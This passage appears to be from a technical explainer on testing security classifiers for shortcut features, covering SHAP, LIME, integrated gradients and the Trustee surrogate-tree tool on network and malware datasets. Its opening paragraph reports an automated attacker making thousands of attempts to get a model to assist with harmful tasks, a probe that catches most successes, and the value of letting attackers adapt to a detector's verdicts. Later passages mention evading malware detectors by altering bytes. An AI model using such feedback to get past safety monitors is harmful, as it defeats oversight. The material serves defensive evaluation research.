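Replaying old attacks is a weaker test of a detector than letting an attacker adapt to it. Alfano and colleagues took 15,507 attempts by an automated attacker called Shade to make Beam assist with 88 kinds of harmful task, of which 1,282 had succeeded. The Iris Cyber Probe flagged all but 87 of the successes, which reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. Shade had adapted to Beam's own safeguards but received no feedback from the probe. For 16 of the 88 tasks, at least one successful attack went unflagged,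 and an attacker who could see which ones got through would reuse them. To measure resistance to such an attacker, a test must give it the detector's verdicts and let it revise its attacks, as malware authors already do with VirusTotal.

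## How can feature attributions show that a classifier relies on the wrong features?

Tests on later data or on a new source can show that a classifier fails, but they rarely show which features cause the failure. Feature attribution can help because it assigns each input feature a share of the score for one prediction. For Drebin, the shares are the weights of the strings in an app. In a neural network or a large collection of decision trees, the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, so researchers need a rule for dividing the score among them.

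### Three ways to divide up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP starts from the classifier's average output and reveals the input's features one at a time. It credits each feature with the change in output that revealing it causes, averaged over every possible order.

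Suppose a traffic classifier uses only two features, and gives one connection a 0.90 probability of being malicious.

| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Start time | 0.40 |
| Destination port | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.90 |

If the start time comes first, it adds 0.30 and the port then adds 0.50. If the port comes first, it adds 0.10 and the start time then adds 0.70. The shares are the averages:

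start time: (0.30 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.50

destination port: (0.50 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30

Together with the starting value of 0.10, they add up to the output of 0.90. For *n* features, the share of feature *i* is

φ_i = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], over all sets S of features without i

Here v(S) is the average output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the proportion of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

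Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley division of a model's output among its features has three properties: the shares add up to the output, an absent feature gets a share of zero, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof assumes that we know v(S), the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, but v(S) is hard to calculate. Software often fills in the unknown features from other examples, as if all features were independent. This can create impossible connections, such as one where the sender transmits more bytes than the connection's total.

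An exact calculation requires evaluating 4,096 sets for 12 features and would be infeasible for Drebin's 545,000 strings, so SHAP usually relies on approximations. In a linear model with independent features, each feature's share can be calculated directly by multiplying its weight by the difference between its value and its average. If 5% of apps requested SEND_SMS, Drebin's weight of 0.84 would give the permission a share of 0.84 × 0.95 = 0.80 in an app that requests it, and −0.04 in an app that doesn't.

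LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, imitates the classifier in the neighbourhood of one input. It makes many copies of the input with random features removed, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a weighted sum *g* to the outputs *f* by minimizing

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², over all copies z

where π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The weights in *g* are the explanation, and a limit on their number keeps it short. If LIME obtained the four outputs in the table, and π halved with each removed feature, the start time would get 0.57 and the port 0.37. With the constant term of −0.08 these add up to 0.86, so LIME's shares need not reproduce the score exactly.

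Integrated gradients is a method for neural networks. A gradient measures how much the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. It can be zero for a feature that matters, because a score near its maximum may no longer respond to small changes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

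IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα, for α from 0 to 1

These shares add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. They can differ from Shapley values even for a simple function, such as one that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the first number is smaller all along the straight line between them, so integrated gradients gives it the whole output of 1. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time, and only the second change raises the output, so each number gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They also proved a uniqueness result for their method, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of path in advance.

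None of the three methods shows whether a classifier should rely on a feature. Judging that requires knowledge of the attack and of how researchers collected the data.

### A botnet detector that learned the date

Nadeem and colleagues demonstrated such a check on CTU-13, the collection of connection summaries introduced earlier. It contains about 64.9 million benign connections and 1.5 million malicious ones. The malicious connections came from virtual machines that researchers had infected with real malware. These machines belonged to botnets, which are networks of computers under an attacker's control. The team trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and a single decision tree with nine nodes. The gradient boosting model had a balanced accuracy of 86.4%, and the single tree had 83.6%.

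The team then calculated explanations for 140 test connections, of which the boosted model had classified 100 correctly and 40 incorrectly. SHAP showed that the model relied strongly on destination port, source port and start time.

The destination port is a plausible clue, since it usually indicates which service a connection is for, but the source port isn't, because the operating system assigns it more or less arbitrarily. The source port predicted the label in CTU-13 only because the virtual machines used a small range of port numbers.

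The start time is a worse feature to rely on. CTU-13 records it as Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970, so every new connection has a higher value than any in the training data. Two of the decision tree's rules compare the start time with fixed values, which correspond to 21:25 on 13 August 2011 and 16:52 on 15 August 2011 (UTC). All traffic since then falls on the same side of both, so these rules can no longer distinguish one new connection from another.

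To check the boosted model, Nadeem and colleagues took a benign connection that it had classified as malicious with a probability of 65%. They moved the start time back four weeks and changed nothing about the traffic itself. The predicted probability of an attack fell to 6%, and the model now classified the connection as benign. This is only one connection, but the change is too large to dismiss.

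Ordinary feature selection would probably have kept both features, since it favours those that predict the label well. Arp and colleagues recommend explanation methods for finding such correlations, partly because the statistical corrections used in other fields need information that security researchers rarely have.

### Is a lower score an improvement?

Nadeem and colleagues removed the start time and source port and retrained both models. Balanced accuracy fell from 86.4% to 74.4% for the boosted model and from 83.6% to 58.1% for the tree. Guessing gives 50%, so the boosted model lost a third of its advantage over guessing and the tree lost three quarters.

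They count this as an improvement because the two features had made the classifiers look better than they would be on real traffic. The lower figures are probably better estimates of future performance, but they don't prove that the retrained classifiers would outperform the originals in use. The team did not test either version on new data.

An evaluator could test whether removing the features helped by running the original and retrained versions on labelled connections from another network and a later period, with benign and malicious traffic from the same days. If it did, the retrained version should score higher. If both versions scored close to 50%, the remaining features would be of little use on this data either.

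Ribeiro and colleagues ran this kind of test on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The team compared the classifier with a version trained without many such words, using the original test messages and a new set of 1,638 web pages on the same two subjects.

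| Training data | Accuracy on original test messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Many header words and names removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier scored higher on the original test. In a further experiment, people without machine learning expertise used LIME explanations to mark words for removal. The classifiers retrained without those words also did better on the web pages, which the participants had never seen. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from text, where most people can recognize an irrelevant word, and judging whether a source port is relevant takes more expertise.

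Explanations can also help experts notice a shortcut. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible feature. After seeing them, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

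Like CTU-13, the Kitsune collection of network attacks has a problem with dates. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) trained a classifier on Kitsune using only ports, addresses and times. Its F1, averaged over the classes, was 0.984, which was suspiciously high for so few features. SHAP ranked absolute time as the most important feature. Kitsune joins recordings from separate sessions, one for each type of attack, so the classifier could use the time to identify the attack. Without the time, F1 fell to 0.662.

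Vela and Pellicer found no such problem in UNSW-NB15, although it also contains absolute times. An evaluator therefore cannot reject a feature by its name alone, and has to check how it relates to the labels in each dataset.

### Tracing an error back to the training data

Attributions can also help explain single errors, although SHAP and LIME often rank the features of the same connection differently. Nadeem and colleagues examined an attack that the boosted model missed. According to SHAP, destination port 3389 pushed the score strongly towards benign.

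The model had learned to treat port 3389 as a sign of harmless traffic, which looks wrong to a security analyst. The port belongs to the remote desktop protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer from elsewhere, and attackers often target machines that offer it over the internet. The model learned this association because the machines that use remote desktop in its training data, CTU-13, are mostly benign.

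A false alarm had a similar cause. SHAP attributed it to a connection state code of 54 and to 186 bytes sent by the source. These values mean little by themselves, but Nadeem and colleagues found that they occurred almost exclusively in malicious training examples.

Both explanations fit the evidence, but counts of single values can't fully prove them, because a boosted model also uses combinations of values. A stronger test would be to add malicious remote desktop connections to the training data, retrain the model, and check whether it catches the missed attack. Removing the destination port would be a poor remedy, since the port helps detect many other attacks. The problem here is the sample of traffic, and the model needs more representative examples.

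### Empty space in Windows programs

Some malware detectors read a program's raw bytes rather than hand-chosen features, so an evaluator has no list of feature names to inspect. For these detectors, *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) divides each file into regions and measures how much of the attribution falls in each.

They tested two neural networks, MalConv and BBDNN, on 210 malicious programs and 210 benign ones from a fresh installation of Windows 11. They calculated integrated gradients for every byte, with an empty file as the baseline. Then they squared the values, added them up within each region, and divided each sum by the total for the file.

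The DOS header, slack bytes and overlay should provide little evidence of whether a program is malicious. The DOS header is kept only for compatibility with an old operating system, slack bytes are the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections, and the overlay is data appended after the last section. The table gives the average shares, with the remainder calculated from the others.

| Region | MalConv, goodware | MalConv, malware | BBDNN, goodware | BBDNN, malware |
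|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code | 53.9% | 51.1% | 48.0% | 55.3% |
| Slack bytes | 25.7% | 9.1% | 40.8% | 11.2% |
| DOS header | 4.9% | 7.1% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| Overlay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rest of the file | 15.5% | 32.7% | 8.9% | 30.8% |

Program code received the largest share in every column, but slack bytes received up to 41%. An attacker can change slack bytes without affecting what the program does.

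The shares are only a rough measure of reliance. Squaring gives a few large values more influence than many small ones, and it removes the sign, so the table doesn't show whether slack bytes made a file look benign or malicious. Larger regions also tend to receive larger shares. The high figures for goodware may partly reflect the choice of files, since programs from one Windows folder probably have similar layouts.

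The zero for the overlay is not reassuring, because the networks would usually not have received the overlay. MalConv reads only the first megabyte of a file and BBDNN only the first 100 kilobytes, while most of the files were longer than a megabyte.

Perasso and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and they did not alter the suspect bytes to see whether the verdicts changed. Nadeem and colleagues describe earlier research that ran this test on file headers. The researchers used integrated gradients to find a few header bytes in malware, then changed those bytes and evaded the detector. The same test on slack bytes would show whether the large shares correspond to a real weakness.

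### Shortcuts in encrypted traffic

Classifiers of encrypted traffic are meant to identify the application or malware family that produced it. Because the content is unreadable, they depend on packet headers, sizes and timing, which often contain traces of how researchers recorded the data.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, looked for such traces in 19 public datasets without using feature attribution. They calculated each header field's adjusted mutual information with the label, which measures how much the field reduces uncertainty about the label, corrected for chance. A person then inspected the highest-ranked fields and decided which had no meaningful connection to the task.

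Measuring each field's mutual information with the label doesn't require a trained classifier, but it can't show which fields a particular classifier uses. It can also miss fields that are informative only in combination. Suppose traffic is malicious exactly when two one-bit fields differ, and all four combinations are equally common. Each field alone has zero mutual information with the label, yet a classifier that uses both is always right. Attributions for that classifier would show that it relies on both fields.

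Wang and colleagues treat suspect fields according to what is wrong with them:

- Addresses, ports and server names may reveal the label directly, because researchers often use them to assign it. These fields are candidates for removal.
- Timestamps and sequence numbers have absolute values that identify a session, but the differences between them are meaningful. For instance, the difference between two timestamps gives the time between packets. The same idea could work for CTU-13, where the time since a machine's previous connection could replace the start time.
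- Some fields depend mainly on the network. The TCP window size, which is how much data a computer is ready to receive, had a very different distribution on a fast, stable connection than on a slow, unreliable one. The divergence between the two distributions was 2.36, compared with 0.06 for packet length.

The team then hid fields from two classifiers on six datasets. Replacing addresses and ports with zeros lowered the accuracy of NetMamba, a neural network, on all six, by between 1.4 and 10.3 points. In Wang and colleagues' own results, hiding server names raised NetMamba's accuracy on three of the six, although they report that it consistently lowers accuracy. They rightly warn against removing the same fields for every task. A server name may be a legitimate clue to which app someone is using, but malware authors can easily change the server names they use.

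The effect of hiding a field also depends on whether it is hidden during training. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, replaced IP addresses with zeros either in the test data alone or in both the training and test data. The table gives the F1 score averaged over the classes.

| Model and dataset | Addresses intact | Zeros in test data only | Zeros in training and test data |
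|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC on USTC-TFC | 0.994 | 0.884 | 0.995 |
| NetMamba on USTC-TFC | 0.994 | 0.864 | 0.994 |
| ET-BERT on CSTNET-TLS 1.3 | 0.824 | 0.043 | 0.353 |

Replacing the addresses with zeros in only the test data lowered the scores of YaTC and NetMamba by 0.11 to 0.13, but both recovered fully after retraining without the addresses. They had relied on the addresses but could classify this test data equally well without them. ET-BERT recovered only part of its loss, either because the addresses carried information that other fields lacked or because the zeros didn't suit what it had learned in pretraining.

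Changing a feature only at test time shows whether a trained model is sensitive to it, as when one start time was moved back in the CTU-13 example. Removing the feature and retraining, which was also done in that example, shows whether other features can replace it.

A full recovery after retraining can still be misleading, because the other fields may be shortcuts too. Yu and colleagues also split USTC-TFC so that no computer opened connections in both the training and test data. YaTC's F1 was then 0.752, compared with 0.991 when they split the connections at random.

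### From a suspicious feature to a tested conclusion

An evaluator can combine these checks into one procedure.

1. **Attribute.** Calculate attributions for correct and incorrect predictions in both classes. If there are too many to read, choose examples that differ in their important features. Ribeiro and colleagues provide an algorithm for this, and it helped people pick the better of two classifiers more often than random examples did.

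2. **Compare with domain knowledge.** List the features that should matter for each kind of attack, ideally before looking at the attributions. *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics* (2025) derives such lists from ATT&CK and D3FEND, two public catalogues of attack and defence techniques. The direction of the effect matters as well as the name. Destination port could appear on many such lists, but port 3389 made an attack look harmless.

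3. **Perturb.** Give the suspect feature other realistic values in many examples, leave the rest unchanged, and count how many verdicts change. If few do, the attribution may have exaggerated the feature's importance.

4. **Remove.** Take out the feature, or replace it with a form that should hold elsewhere, such as a time difference. Look for other features that carry the same information, since a classifier can switch to those.

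5. **Retrain.** Train the classifier again and compare the two versions on the original test data. A large drop means that the old score depended on the feature. A small drop doesn't mean that the old classifier ignored it. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a feature called Number ranked high in an intrusion detector for household and industrial devices, but removing it changed F1 by only 0.00002.

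6. **Retest on new data.** Run both versions on data from a later period and from another source. Only this step can show whether the change improved generalization.

Testing on new data can also reveal unsuspected faults. After removing the timestamp and making other changes, Vela and Pellicer ran their system on ordinary traffic from their own computer, and it classified all 111 events as malicious. Using SHAP, they found that one feature counted a computer's recent events without dividing by the observation time, so a short burst of normal activity looked like a sustained attack. They also found that their software had been ignoring the labels for different kinds of attack during training.

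They corrected both faults, added more attack categories and retrained the model. On the same recording, the new model classified about 87% of the events as normal. But the recording had guided the corrections, so a fair test of the new model would need a different recording.

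## How can a simple copy of a classifier help predict where it will fail?

A surrogate model is a simple model, often a decision tree, trained to imitate a complex classifier. It can directly show general patterns in the classifier's predictions, whereas feature attribution explains one prediction at a time, so an evaluator has to compare many explanations to find a pattern. A decision tree sorts each input by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and each path through the questions is a rule that a person can read. If a rule has nothing to do with the attack, the evaluator can create examples that break it and check whether the original classifier fails on them.

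### How Trustee builds a tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, presented Trustee, a tool that extracts such trees from network classifiers. It needs only a dataset, usually the training data, and the classifier's answer for any input. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the classifier on the data and replace the true labels with its answers.
2. Draw a random sample of these examples, split it in two, and train a decision tree on one part.
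3. Run the tree on the other part, find the examples where it disagrees with the classifier, and add them to the data again with the classifier's answers. Later samples will then contain more of these difficult cases.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 *N* times and keep the tree that imitates the classifier best.
5. Prune this tree to the *k* branches that decide the most examples.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 *S* times and choose the pruned tree that agrees most with the others.

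Jacobs and colleagues suggest starting with N = 50, S = 10, k = 10 and samples of M = 30% of the data. With these settings, Trustee trains 500 trees, prunes the best ten and returns one.

Step 4 selects for fidelity, which is how closely a tree's outputs match the classifier's. Trustee measures fidelity as an F1 score, using the classifier's outputs in place of the true labels. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 connections, and the tree flags 95 of those and 5 others. Precision and recall are both 0.95, so fidelity is 0.95. It would still be 0.95 if 40 of the classifier's 100 flagged connections were false positives, because fidelity does not depend on whether the classifier's outputs are correct.

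Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) makes this explicit for models that output probabilities. If f(X) is the classifier's output, g(X) the surrogate's, and μ the distribution of inputs, their disagreement is

D_μ(g, f) = E[(g(X) − f(X))²], for X drawn from μ

A surrogate can have a small D on traffic like the training data and a large D on next year's traffic.

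Step 6 selects for agreement, which is how often two trees give the same answer for the same inputs. Jacobs and colleagues ran Trustee 50 times on one classifier without this step. Most of the trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the others on only about 80% of inputs, so a single run could have produced one of these unusual trees.

Pruning makes the tree readable but removes detail. One tree had 899 nodes before pruning, far too many to check by hand. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the smaller branches mostly reflect overfitting and can be ignored. That is reasonable when looking for a dominant shortcut, but the tree may classify a rare attack entirely in branches that pruning removed.

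### A VPN detector that read the headers

A VPN (virtual private network) sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel. Jacobs and colleagues examined a neural network from 2017 that uses 784 bytes of a session to classify it as VPN or ordinary traffic. Its developers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee produced a decision tree with only three tests, each on the value of one byte, that matched the network's classifications perfectly on the test data.

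The three questions rely on differences between the recordings that have nothing to do with VPNs. The first question is whether byte 49 is at most 17. The recordings of ordinary traffic all began with an Ethernet header, which contains the hardware addresses of the computers involved, but about 90% of the VPN recordings had no such header. In most VPN samples, byte 49 therefore gave the transport protocol, which was always 6 or 17. In ordinary traffic, it was part of a hardware address and usually had a higher value. The other two questions, about bytes 43 and 47, dealt with the few exceptions.

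The tree also predicts that the network will misclassify all of the VPN samples if bytes 43, 47 and 49 are changed to values typical of ordinary traffic. Jacobs and colleagues tested this, then altered longer stretches of the input. The scores are averages over the two classes.

| Bytes altered | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.956 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.861 | 0.856 |
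| 0 to 63 | 0.757 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.555 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes changed nothing, so the specific prediction was wrong. But the broader suspicion was correct, because performance fell steadily as more of the headers were altered. With the first 128 bytes altered, average recall was 0.555, barely better than the 0.5 from guessing. A missing header shifts every later byte, so the network can detect it from many different bytes, and the tree needed only three of them to reproduce the network's answers.

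So perfect fidelity on ordinary data didn't carry over to altered data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) likewise found that simplified versions of language models trained on artificial languages and computer code matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on new kinds of input. Some simplified versions generalized worse than the original and some better, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate for a network trained on California housing data stayed faithful for homes in the highest-income tenth, which the training data excluded, but not for those in the lowest-income tenth.

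Jacobs and colleagues altered only the test data, so part of the drop to 0.398 may come from the unfamiliar input, as with the zeroed IP addresses in the previous section.

### A Heartbleed detector that missed every new attack

Heartbleed is a flaw in software that encrypts web connections. An attacker sends the server a short message but claims it is much longer, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with data from its own memory. CIC-IDS2017, the collection of staged attacks that Campos also used, contains a few Heartbleed connections.

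Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on this collection to recognize 13 kinds of attack. It classified Heartbleed perfectly, but the test data contained only three Heartbleed connections, so the score was weak evidence. Trustee's tree, pruned to three branches, identified Heartbleed by checking whether the server's largest packet exceeded about 12,000 bytes. This rule is sensible because the attack makes the server send too much data.

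The team then removed that feature and looked for others that could replace it. The total time between the server's packets also separated Heartbleed from other traffic almost perfectly, which made less sense. The original recordings showed that the attack tool had kept its connections open between messages, which made these times unusually long, but a real attacker could close the connection after each reply.

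To test this, the team made 1,000 new Heartbleed connections with the same tool, closing each one once the server had leaked its data. The packets were about as large as before, but the total times were much shorter, and the classifier missed all 1,000 connections.

The pruned tree had not predicted this result. Its rule would still have caught the new attacks, because the server's packets remained large. The random forest evidently depended on timing, or something related to it, more than the tree suggested. An evaluator who had read only the first tree would probably have approved the classifier. The useful clue came from removing the top feature and checking which other features could replace it.

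### A model with thousands of alternatives

The Trustee paper also examines nPrintML, which gives a learning algorithm the bits of each packet header instead of features chosen by experts. Each example covers the first five packets of a connection and has 4,480 features. Each feature is the value of one bit, 1 or 0, or −1 if the bit doesn't exist. The model had an F1 of 0.999 on CIC-IDS2017.

The tree, which had a fidelity of 0.999, first split on bits of the time to live (TTL), a counter that each router lowers by one as it forwards a packet. Computers start the counter at different values depending on their operating system. In this dataset, the attacks came from outside the network and the benign traffic from inside, and most attacks came from one machine running Kali Linux. The TTL therefore indicated which machine had sent a packet.

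Removing the TTL did not help. Jacobs and colleagues removed the TTL bits and other prominent features step by step, retraining the model each time, and F1 was still 0.990 when only bits from the TCP options field remained. With so many features and so few machines, almost any part of a packet can identify the sender.

Yu and colleagues later measured this kind of redundancy on the VPN recordings. A classifier that used only the destination port lost 48 points of F1 when the team stopped packets of one connection from appearing in both the training and test data, so the port's predictive value depended on that overlap. But when they removed the port from a classifier that used all the fields and retrained it, F1 fell by only 0.1 points.

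To test nPrintML elsewhere, Jacobs and colleagues recorded 12 hours of traffic on a university campus. They used Suricata, an established intrusion detection system, to label about 1,300 connections of each of three kinds.

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| Denial of service | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |

Suricata's alerts are imperfect labels, but errors in them are unlikely to explain a complete failure on one class. The tree helps explain the failure on port scans, in which an attacker contacts many ports to see which ones answer. One of the tree's rules recognized scans by a −1 in place of a second packet, because most scans in the training data had only one packet. On the campus network, most scanners sent a second packet to cancel the connection, so the rule failed.

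Sometimes a tree correctly predicts a failure. Kitsune, the anomaly detector behind the dataset of the same name, gives traffic a higher score the more unusual it looks. Trustee's tree for an attack by the Mirai botnet used only the volume of packets. When Jacobs and colleagues spread the infected devices' requests over more time without changing their order, the scores fell into the range of normal traffic.

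### Using the rules to collect better data

A rule can also show what the training data lacks. Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023, *In Search of netUnicorn*) built a platform for generating network traffic and used Trustee to decide what to generate. To detect attackers who guess passwords on a web server, they trained four kinds of model on traffic from a campus network and tested them on machines at three cloud providers.

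All four models scored perfectly on the campus data but poorly in the cloud, mainly because of false alarms. Their trees all first checked whether the TTL was at most 63. Nearly all the machines that produced benign traffic on campus had the same TTL, so the models treated other values as malicious. The team collected new data from a more varied set of machines.

The next trees split first on the size of the server's TCP window, which the team considered another shortcut. For the third dataset, they slowed the attack tool by making it open a new connection for each guess, and they added a greater amount and variety of benign traffic.

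| Training data | F1 on campus data | F1 in the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.56–0.66 |
| More varied machines | 0.97–1.00 | 0.61–0.78 |
| Slower attacks, more varied benign traffic | 0.88–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |

The score on the training network fell as the score on the other network rose. Something similar happened when Ribeiro and colleagues removed header words from their newsgroup data. Simpler remedies helped less. Doubling the original data gave an F1 of 0.51 to 0.57 in the cloud. Dropping the TTL from the original data gave 0.55 to 0.87, depending on the model. The team had used the cloud results in deciding that the window size was a shortcut, so by the third round the cloud was no longer a fully independent test.

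The final trees showed no obvious shortcut. They used packet lengths and how much these varied, which makes sense for an attack that repeats nearly the same request. Then the team changed the attack tool from Patator to Hydra, and F1 fell to between 0.81 and 0.87. Training on attacks from both tools raised it to between 0.91 and 0.96.

### Why a clean tree proves little

Jacobs and colleagues emphasize that one confirmed shortcut is enough to show that a classifier can't be trusted to generalize, but finding none does not show that it can. The switch to Hydra illustrates this. A claim about all future traffic is false if it fails a single test, and a tree covers only the patterns in the data used to build it. The tree may also miss a shortcut because the branch containing it was pruned, or because the tree used a different feature that carried the same information.

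Only the new test can show whether a suspicious rule is a shortcut. Jacobs and colleagues point out that a small tree may just mean the task is easy, and changing the three bytes in the VPN rule had no effect. If a classifier fails the test, that refutes only a particular claim. Kitsune failed on slower Mirai traffic, but it might still detect other attacks if it had representative training data.

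D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) explain in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* why ordinary test scores aren't enough to predict where a classifier will fail. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. For example, two VPN detectors could both score 0.99, one by checking for a missing header and the other by measuring packet sizes. The score is no basis for choosing between them, and something as arbitrary as a random starting value may determine which one the developer gets.

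Underspecification differs from faults in the data that make a shortcut necessary for the best score. Such faults should give all identically trained models the same defect. An evaluator can tell the two apart by training the same model several times with different random seeds and giving every version a stress test, which checks one stated expectation, such as that a Heartbleed detector catches the attack whether or not the connection stays open. If the versions score alike on held-out data but very differently on the stress test, the training procedure is underspecified, and the evaluator could choose a version that passes. If they all fail in the same way, the problem is probably in the data.

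Jacobs and colleagues use "underspecification" more loosely than D'Amour and colleagues, for any classifier that relies on shortcuts or fails on out-of-distribution data. Their experiments do not separate D'Amour and colleagues' two cases. The failure of the first password-guessing detectors looks more like a fault in the data, since four different learning methods produced the same first rule and all did badly in the cloud. New data was the right remedy there.

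In January 2025, Trustee's developers reviewed nine published models in *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!* (Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues) and judged none of them credible. This doesn't show that every network classifier has these faults, because the review was informal and included only models the team could reproduce. All nine had also reported F1 scores close to 1, where one would expect to find shortcuts. The developers concede that decision trees can't adequately imitate every complex model.

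An earlier essay by the same group, *A NetAI Manifesto (Part I)* (Willinger, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), describes Trustee as especially good at refuting claims that a model works. The group hoped that trees would also teach experts new, valid ways to recognize attacks, but knew of no example in networking at the time.

### Have newer traffic models learned better rules?

Foundation models for network traffic learn from large amounts of unlabelled traffic before developers adapt them to particular tasks. This broader training might make them depend less on the quirks of one dataset. A revised version of *netFound* (Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested this by correcting known shortcuts in two datasets.

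For Heartbleed, the team split the connections between attacks, following the Trustee study. The other dataset, Crossmarket, contains traffic from phone apps, and the task is to identify the app. The TCP options field contains timestamps unique to each app, so the team removed that field. The table shows the F1 score for Heartbleed and, for Crossmarket, how often the correct app was among the model's top ten predictions, both as percentages.

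| Model | Heartbleed, original | Heartbleed, corrected | Crossmarket, original | Crossmarket, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 99.99 | 0.00 | 99.8 | 32.8 |
| YaTC | 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.7 | 63.5 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 99.99 | 0.00 | 97.2 | 87.0 |
| netFound-large | 99.98 | 99.98 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

Three of the four models failed on Heartbleed just as the random forest had. Pretraining on more traffic evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning a shortcut when a small labelled dataset contains one.

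The team that ran the comparison also built the fourth model, netFound. It reads packet headers but no message content or IP addresses, and its designers can exclude other fields known to reveal the label. Its unchanged Crossmarket score suggests that it never used the timestamp. It looked like the worst of the four on the original data, but on the corrected data it beat ET-BERT and, narrowly, YaTC. Pcap-Encoder still did much better. Excluding suspicious fields prevents a model from using them but doesn't guarantee that it will do well with the rest.

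Yu and colleagues also applied their split by computer to the recordings that the VPN detector used. F1 fell from 0.78 with a random split to 0.23 with the split by computer for YaTC, and from 0.73 to 0.24 for NetMamba. This test needs no surrogate. It can't show which features the models used to recognize the computers, but it measures the loss in performance more directly than a surrogate tree does.

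### Packed programs and Windows malware

Packing compresses or encrypts a program and adds code that restores it when it runs. Malware authors pack their programs to hide the contents, and ordinary developers do it to save space or protect their code. If most of the malware in a dataset is packed and most of the goodware is not, a detector can score well by recognizing packing.

In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) used Trustee to look for this in detectors that read program files without running them. They made six datasets of about 8,792 programs each. Half of each dataset was packed malware and the rest was goodware, of which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% was packed. For each mix, they trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, five times on samples with little overlap. They ran Trustee on each model and then examined the important features in the program files by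 hand.

When none of the benign programs were packed, the leading feature in four of five runs was the text "QQSV". These letters are four common machine instructions read as text. The instructions came from a widely used compiler, and packing usually hides them. In the first run, QQSV appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign programs and 339 of the 4,396 malicious ones. A detector that labeled programs with QQSV benign and all others malicious would be right about 80% of the time.

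Adding packed goodware made QQSV less useful, and in most of the remaining runs the leading feature was instead a short byte sequence from a digital certificate, which identifies a program's publisher. In the mix with 40% packed goodware, one such sequence occurred in 63% of the benign programs and 4% of the malicious ones. Certificates remained the leading signal even when every program was packed.

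Mohammed and Zhang conclude that 85% to 90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour. The exact share is doubtful because it depends on how they sorted features into behaviour and artifacts. They count sequences of instructions as behaviour but QQSV, also a sequence of instructions, as an artifact. In the mix with 80% packed goodware, instruction sequences make up seven of the 15 features they list as most important, and account for 15% to 24% of the total importance in each run.

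Certificates are also less clearly a shortcut than a misplaced header, because legitimate companies sign their software more often than malware authors do, which makes a valid signature evidence that a file is benign. But these features record only that certain bytes are present, not whether the signature is valid. A detector that relies on them may flag unsigned goodware, and an attacker could try copying a certificate into a malicious file.

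The datasets limit what the study can show about packing, because none of them contained unpacked malware. In the mix without packed goodware, all the malware was packed and none of the goodware was, so any accurate detector would have looked like a packing detector. In the fully packed mix, packing couldn't separate the classes. The results show that the models adapted to each mix, but not how much weight a detector would give to packing if the data included both packed and unpacked samples of malware and goodware.

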